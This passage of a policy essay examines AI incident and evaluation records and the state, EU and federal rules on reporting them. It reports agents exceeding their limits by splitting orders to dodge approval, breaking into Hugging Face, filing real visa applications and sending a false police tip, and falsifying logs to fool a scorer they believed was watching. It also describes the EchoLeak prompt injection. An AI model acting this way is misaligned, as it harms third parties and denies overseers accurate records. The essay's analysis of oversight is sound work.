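# Should AI Incident and Evaluation Records Be Treated as Critical National Data?

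## The records, who holds them, and what protected status would mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold most of the evidence about how those systems fail. They have logs of what a system did before an accident, notes on near misses, findings from people who tried to break the system before release, and scores from structured tests. Outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. This has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a bank account, because their mistakes can affect people who never agreed to use them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form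 on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

One proposal would treat these records as "critical national data", meaning records that a state requires companies to keep, secure and use in the public interest. US law has no established category of that name, so supporters would have to specify which records it would cover and how it would protect them.

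### Four kinds of record

A hypothetical case shows how the records differ. A medical supplier uses an AI agent to reorder stock, and a manager must approve any order above $5,000. Before release, the developer ran the agent through 200 simulated purchasing tasks, and it kept to the spending limit in 194 of them. That score and the transcripts are an evaluation result. A tester then tried to make the agent overspend and found that it would split a large order into small ones if its instructions stressed that stock must never run out. The tester's write-up is a red-team finding, since red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In March, after release, the agent split a real order, but it was a near miss because a clerk at the wholesaler spotted the duplicates and cancelled them. One afternoon in April, it placed four orders of $4,500 each, nobody stopped it, and the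 supplier owed $18,000 that no manager had approved. The software's running record of that afternoon is the incident log.

| Record | What it contains | Who creates it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | Prompts, the model's reasoning text, its actions, tool responses, timestamps | Software at the developer or at the business using the agent | Those firms; investigators, if the firms agree or a law compels them |
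| Near-miss report | What almost went wrong and what stopped it | Staff, users or an automated monitor | The firm that received it |
| Red-team finding | The pressure applied, the system's behaviour, the severity, a proposed fix | The developer's testers or outside specialists | Developer and testers; the public, where the developer publishes it |
| Evaluation result | Tasks, model version, settings, scores, transcripts | The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator | Developer and evaluator; the public sees selected scores |

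Near misses are the least collected type of record in the table. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries do so routinely. Automated monitoring fills only part of the gap. In a study it cites of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

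Government testing bodies are another source. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says the UK government's AI Security Institute revealed in August 2026 that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Developers also share some findings with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning and research group, describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts at unauthorised access and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much they use it.

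### From the raw log to the published summary

The log of the April overspending is thousands of lines long. It includes the agent's standing instructions, which required it both to keep ten days' stock on the shelf and to seek approval for orders above $5,000. It also includes the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. There the agent wrote that the manager was away until Monday and that four smaller orders would need no approval. The log also shows a warning from the wholesaler's website about possible duplicates, which the agent dismissed.

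A week later an engineer writes a five-page internal after-action report. It traces the overspending to a check that looked at each order separately and recommends checking a running total instead. The engineer also admits that a tester had seen the same trick before release and that the fix was delayed. The report summarizes the chain of thought in one sentence and leaves out the duplicate warning, which seemed irrelevant. An analyst who later suspects that the agent habitually dismisses warnings cannot check this from the report.

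The company then publishes two sentences saying that an agent placed orders above its authorised limit and that the company has strengthened its spending controls. The published version omits the conflict between the two instructions, the March near miss, the dates and the tester's finding. A reader can do little more with it than add the event to a count of overspending cases.

The other records, though, contain information that the raw log lacks. For example, the admission about the tester appears only in the after-action report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that investigators need technical context and organisational context (approvals, documented safeguards, assumptions about risk), and no log of the agent's actions contains the organisational context.

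What would an outside analyst need to work out why the agent did it? Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors are choices in design and training, such as the check that looked at orders one by one. Contextual factors are conditions at the time, here the conflicting instructions and the absent manager. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, and the label implies nothing about a human-like mind. To test which factors were at work, the analyst needs three bodies of information:

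- Activity logs: every input to and output from the model and its scaffolding (the surrounding code that connects it to users and tools), including prompts, web pages it read, reasoning text and actions, with timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation and access: the exact model version and settings, how the developer trained it, what changed in recent updates and, in severe cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the failure.
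- Tool information: which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it got access, what state they were in before and after, and what errors they returned.

Ezell and colleagues would let some incident reports include only redacted logs, the model version and a basic description of the tools, with developers keeping the complete set of information for investigators who ask. This works only if the developer still has the complete set when they ask. When the paper was written, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. If the medical supplier had noticed the $18,000 only in its quarterly accounts, the log might well have been gone by then. Even in a complete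 log, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

Public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, lack all three bodies of information. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described what happened but left out the prompts, the reasoning text and the design of the filters, so outsiders could not establish why the assistant complied or judge how well Microsoft's repair worked.

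### Which events count

In ordinary use, an AI incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke through limits its operator had set. Official definitions differ on whether harm must actually have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts events that led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incidents" similarly. California's list, as Sidhu and colleagues note, also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and counts near misses as incidents.

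In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published a set of voluntary practices with definitions based on control instead of harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the current administration's term for advanced AI, defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects no one outside. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing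 so".

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. The medical supplier's overspending would be only a control incident, because no one's systems were attacked, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of this type. Data theft through EchoLeak would be a cybersecurity incident, since an attacker supplied the instructions. The word "significant" leaves a good deal to judgement. A company could argue in good faith that $18,000 of surgical gloves is not significant, and the case might then never be recorded as a control incident.

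### Five parts of protected status

Protecting a record can mean at least five different things, and a legislature could adopt any of them without the others.

The most basic duty is to preserve records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows how evidence may never be recorded. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access until April 2026, and anyone looking for the flagged exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Outsiders may not even know whether a record exists. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar was still asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments where its models had misbehaved. NIST's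 *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection among the areas for future work.

A law that creates a duty to report must specify what the holder reports, to whom and how soon. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI, the most capable models, as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research, and argues that the law should require reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants a narrow mandate. It says companies should generally share near misses and other early signals through voluntary channels, because overly broad reporting triggers could discourage them from volunteering this information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests lightening the burden by matching the amount of supporting documentation required to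 the severity of the incident.

A statute might limit the disclosure and legal use of reports by exempting them from public records laws, keeping them out of court (an evidentiary privilege), or waiving some penalties for those who report (a safe harbour). Hoefer explains that companies want such limits because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next failure.

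Securing the records means protecting them from both theft and alteration. A red-team finding can show attackers how to exploit a system, so a store of them is worth stealing. A company that holds the only copy of a damaging log could edit it, which is why the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. Removing names is weak protection by itself because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers have recovered personal information from supposedly anonymous data.

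The remaining part is access for public benefit, which means some way for researchers, other developers and the public to gain from what the records contain. An opinion piece in Independent Australia suggests fuller confidential reports for regulators and standardised summaries for everyone else. Ezell and colleagues think such arrangements are especially needed where only regulators can read the files, because regulators may lack the technical staff to analyse them.

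### What the reports are for

Which of these parts a country needs depends on what it wants to use the reports for, and governments have often not decided this. In cybersecurity, Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents. Only three of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. Healey argues that efforts to harmonise reporting will keep failing until governments decide which actions and decisions a report should lead to, because those determine when it is due and what information it must include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) likewise holds that spotting trends, warning other organisations and responding to incidents require different levels of detail.

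AI reports have at least four purposes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) names awareness of risks, better safety practice among developers and visibility for regulators. Another is emergency response, where speed matters more than completeness. The UK government's *Incident reporting*, which explains its cyber security bill, describes a light notification within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72. Emergency reports therefore require a duty to report and a secure channel, but public access can wait. Learning from reports requires far more detail, including near misses and preserved logs, but often not the company's name. Enforcement requires names, dates and unaltered originals, and a broad ban on using reports in court would severely weaken it. Informing the public requires short, comparable summaries and few limits on disclosing them.

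In the medical supplier's case, learning and enforcement conflict over one sentence, in which the engineer admits that a tester had found the problem before release. Other developers would learn more from that sentence than from the rest of the report, and a court would want it for the same reason. The engineer may never write it down if they expect it to end up in court.

Four positions have formed around these choices:

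- Supporters of confidential reporting would have developers send candid accounts to a public safety body that studies them, shares the lessons and shields those who report.
- Those who see the records mainly as a security matter would protect them as critical infrastructure information or state secrets, with the government controlling access.
- Advocates of public records would publish incident and evaluation findings by default and withhold only what would endanger people or expose private data.
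- Defenders of developer ownership would leave the records with the companies as business property, to be shared by choice or contract or under narrow legal duties.

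## What the law now requires of these records

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office. These laws barely address how records are preserved, and no state law sets how long a developer must keep the log of what an agent did. US federal law has no general reporting requirement, although the White House has demanded reports and several members of Congress want to require them.

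### California

*SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, it was the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

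- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
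- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In the first three cases, somebody has already been harmed. Only the deception clause can cover a warning sign, and only if the sign points towards catastrophe. The medical supplier's $18,000 of unapproved orders falls far short of all of these cases. Much more serious events also fall short. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition. California officials said the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face did not clearly meet it either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

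A developer has 15 days to report after discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Both periods run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident months after it happened and still comply. Hoefer describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, who complained of a delay of about two months. Even if the event had counted as a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline.

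The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The reporting rules do not require logs, the model version or a list of the agent's tools. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but these rules do not require it to. The report might need only two sentences like the ones published about the medical supplier's agent, plus a date and a legal reason.

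The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. The public can also file reports, which the office may review. The office or the state Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

A report is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain it through a records request. The same exemption covers reports from employees under the law's whistleblower rules. But the reporting rules contain no evidentiary privilege, so a plaintiff or prosecutor could still try to obtain a report through the courts. They also contain no safe harbour, so filing a report does not reduce a company's penalties.

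Evaluation results come under separate duties. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments of its own internal use of a model, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. In both cases the developer writes the summary and keeps the test transcripts. If a developer cuts sensitive material from a document it publishes, it must keep the uncut version for five years, which is the only fixed retention period in the law.

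From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The incident reports themselves are meant to benefit the public only through this annual report, which may contain little information. The first edition will have few or no incidents to describe if nothing in 2026 met the definition. One or two qualifying incidents would be hard to anonymise, because so few companies train models of this size.

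### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's law as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main difference for incident records is that New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days. But all three laws use essentially the same definition of an incident, as Fischer and Presta point out, so the shorter deadline does not make more kinds of events reportable.

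In New York, the reports go to a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone much further on preservation by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that rewrote the law largely to follow California's. In a September 2026 review of the state and EU rules, GovAI still recommended that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

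### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to comply.

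The Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it has led to one of several listed harms, and an agent that breaks into a company's computers and reads its files might cause none of them. Fischer and Presta note that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches under the Commission's guidance, but the guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found its account insufficient, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

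The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it and Meta refused. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, to send a final report within 60 days after that, and to keep the relevant information they gathered about the incident for at least five years.

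That five-year period is the closest any of these regimes comes to a preservation rule, but it depends on someone deciding what is relevant. The engineer in the medical supplier's case left the wholesaler's duplicate warning out of the after-action report because it seemed irrelevant, and an engineer applying the code could discard it for the same reason. The commitment also does not protect logs that the company deletes on its normal schedule before anyone notices a problem. The AI Act requires raw logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and a purchasing agent would not normally be classed that way.

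The EU has stricter rules on evaluation results than the states do. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by red-teaming, and record the methods and results in technical documentation that the AI Office can demand. Signatories of the code also give the office a report on each model, including its evaluation results, by the time they release it. So a European regulator can see test results even if nothing has gone wrong. The Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

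GovAI identifies two further weaknesses in the EU regime. The regime does not require an independent investigation of an incident, and it does not make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Another developer could therefore repeat a failure that the AI Office already understands.

### The rules compared

| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
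|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of rights; guidance adds cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
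| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other governments | In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services; in Illinois, state authorities | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Keeping logs | No set period | No set period | Under the code, five years for relevant information about an incident |
| Evaluation results | Summaries only | Chiefly through published safety documents | Results go to the AI Office |
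| Limits on disclosure and use | Exempt from public records law; no bar on use in court | New York exempts reports from its public records law | Officials must keep information confidential |
| What the public gets | Developers' published summaries; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Developers' published safety documents | No routine publication of incident reports |

The table does not include near misses. GovAI wants lawmakers to add them, along with incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its own models. It also asks for better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. A developer cannot report what its model did if neither the developer nor the victim knows that its model was responsible.

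### What California has still to decide

Much depends on how the Office of Emergency Services applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and gives public bodies some power to check. The report identifies three early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident information.

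The law only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold. A company that trains a very capable model with less computation would therefore not have to report incidents involving it to the state. A lower threshold would close that gap but would also cover smaller firms with fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

Detail in a framework matters because it gives officials something to compare an incident with. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to review, within two days, every case of an agent evading an approval limit. If an incident report then shows a three-week delay, officials can see that the developer broke its commitment. They would learn very little from the same report if the developer had committed only to "appropriate monitoring".

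Triage is hard because the office takes reports from anyone. It could receive a few terse statements from developers and many complaints from the public, most of them about chatbots giving bad answers. One of those complaints may come from an outsider who saw only the effects of a real control failure. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The four items the law requires in a report look insufficient for that, at least if officials want to know why an incident happened.

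California can also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but violates California law if it breaks that standard. Because guidance documents qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against a company that opts for it. At present, there are few federal standards the office could designate.

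### Federal demands without a federal duty

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as health care and finance. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the detailed rules for CIRCIA, a separate federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, were still pending in September.

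None of these laws covers the behaviour of an AI system itself. If testing shows that a model hides its actions from supervisors, but no data leaks and no investor loses money, the developer may have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

The White House has tried to fill the gap by demanding reports. In late September 2026 it signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, which President Trump called "morally binding", and set up a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the task force declared that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies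 may well comply because they have strong reasons to keep the White House happy, but such a demand doesn't define an incident or protect the information they hand over.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. It assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. If this arrangement stays in place, security officials will be among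 the first to read the reports, whereas California sends them to an emergency agency and New York to a financial regulator.

The task force may have softened its approach since October's warning that the government would not tolerate delay. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, says the task force advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The item is weak evidence because it relies on an unnamed official and is inconsistent about the date of the meeting. Even if the report is right, advice to agencies would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

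On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. No US law now gives outsiders a view of evaluation records. The auditors could provide one, but the accord remains nonbinding.

### The October key practices

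The most detailed federal text on records is the set of voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after that first meeting. The ten practices are arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit businesses that use such agents.

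One of the document's practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer, this means companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, write after-action reports, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Other practices cover coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. There are also channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

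Some of the preparatory steps also affect records. The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, which would make it harder for a company to decide after an embarrassing event that it was too minor to record. However, the agencies list severity scoring among the areas that need more work, so for now each company must devise its own scale. They also advise opening a channel for reports from outsiders. In the medical supplier's case, the wholesaler's clerk who cancelled the duplicate order in March could have used such a channel to report it, and the developer might have heard of the problem a month before the overspending.

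The practices cover more kinds of event than the state laws do and call for much better evidence. They at least outline four of the five parts of protected status: preserving records, reporting, securing logs and sharing lessons. They cannot supply the fifth, legal limits on how others use a report, because only legislation or a court can keep a document out of evidence. A company that follows all ten practices will therefore have documented its own mistakes thoroughly without any assurance about who will read the record.

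### Bills before Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Representative Moran, would create both the reporting duty and the protection. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event has occurred, and sooner if the risk is imminent or continuing.

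The bill's list of reportable events is far wider than California's. It includes behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or resist being shut down, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also includes theft of model weights and some capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Developers normally learn about capabilities from evaluations, so the bill would make some test results reportable.

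A near miss counts if the event would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety and only luck prevented it, for example because a third party stepped in. The near-miss clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. This exclusion keeps the number of reports down, but it also means officials would rarely learn which safeguards work.

If the medical supplier's agent ran on a covered model, its order-splitting would arguably count as getting round a safeguard, and the developer would have to report it despite the small sum. The March episode would count as well, since the agent had already split a real order before the clerk cancelled it. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the behaviour indicates what the model would do in real use. The exemption would not cover the tester's finding, because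 the March episode made it plain that the agent would split orders in real use.

In return for this the bill offers strong protection:

- Reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws.
- Submitting a report does not give up trade secret protection or lawyer-client privilege.
- Nobody may use a report as evidence, or demand it in discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same goes for material created solely to prepare the report.
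- No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

Agencies may still use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. A developer also remains liable for the underlying event if someone proves the case with evidence obtained independently of the report. The exception for preventing risk could be very broad, since most safety regulation could be described as preventing risk, and the bill does not specify how a court should separate this exception from the ban on using reports to regulate.

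The word "solely" would probably exclude the engineer's after-action report from the protection, because the engineer wrote it to fix the spending check, not to prepare a government filing. A court could still obtain the report's admission that a tester had found the problem before release. Companies might respond by putting their candid analysis only in the protected filing and keeping their engineering reports bland, which would leave their staff with less to learn from.

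The bill is weaker on the other parts of protected status. It requires the Secretary to set procedures against unauthorised disclosure and lets the Secretary inspect records and issue subpoenas, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. But it does not require developers to keep logs for any set period, so logs could be deleted before they are subpoenaed. It also does not provide for research access or public summaries, though Californians would at least get an annual digest. Outside the executive branch, the Secretary would have to notify only ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours for an imminent or continuing serious risk and within 30 days otherwise.

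Senators have been considering broader legislation that, according to Merken and Scarcella, would require AI companies to show that they take sensible precautions against harm from their systems. One proposal sets a "duty of care" standard and would let the Secretary of Commerce ask a company for evidence of those precautions. To comply, a company might have to hand over evaluation results even if no incident had occurred.

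Bills already introduced will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour rules will take effect at about the same time.

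## What happened to the records of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In October it disclosed the visa applications and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. US law did not clearly require either company to show anyone its logs of these events, so outsiders learned mostly what the companies agreed to share.

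### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI started the test on 8 July. It set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from its side and listed 17,613 actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July, that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that the company cut them off on 13 July.

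Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion three days after cutting off the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, which had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials.

OpenAI took longer to work out that the agents were its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own infrastructure, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating. OpenAI realised that the two attacks were the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

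OpenAI's logs had contained the information needed to make the connection all along, but nobody at OpenAI made it until a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would not have started until then.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just published a proposal for handling such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would look into this incident.

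*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators received. Two of them work for METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the data.

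The investigation was planned as a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records everything one agent did and wrote, including its chain of thought. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its findings would have been based on less than a quarter of these.

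OpenAI also supplied a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at length.

Some things were not available:

- The investigators could not query the internal research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore rerun the failure, which Ezell and colleagues consider necessary in severe cases.
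- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data and several times got it.
- The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. METR had earlier proposed three further topics that the agreement left out: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.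 The scope also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own inquiry.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out some of the relevant dates. Fortune (2026) traces the activity that led to the breach back to May, and agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

### How far the logs could be trusted

Wijk and colleagues were allowed to ask only certain questions, but they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored, though they also seem to have wanted to steal the answers. Nobody could have established these motives from Hugging Face's logs of the agents' actions, because the evidence was in the chains of thought, which only OpenAI had.

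The team tested how complete its records were by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, and some appeared to stop early.

The agents had also been trying to falsify the logs. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to edit or delete the evidence. Over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had deliberately inserted. The entries investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no case of an agent successfully changing a log after the fact, but they could not rule it out. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on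 the system that hosted the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the agents under investigation may have been able to alter the evidence before anyone secured it.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far too much for the team to read, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The team found no outright lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

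I would not read all this as a reason to doubt the basic account, since the messages and the transcripts corroborate each other.

The account of what the agents did is well supported. The evidence on subtler tampering is weaker, and the investigation provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI should have prevented the breach.

### What the public and the regulators received

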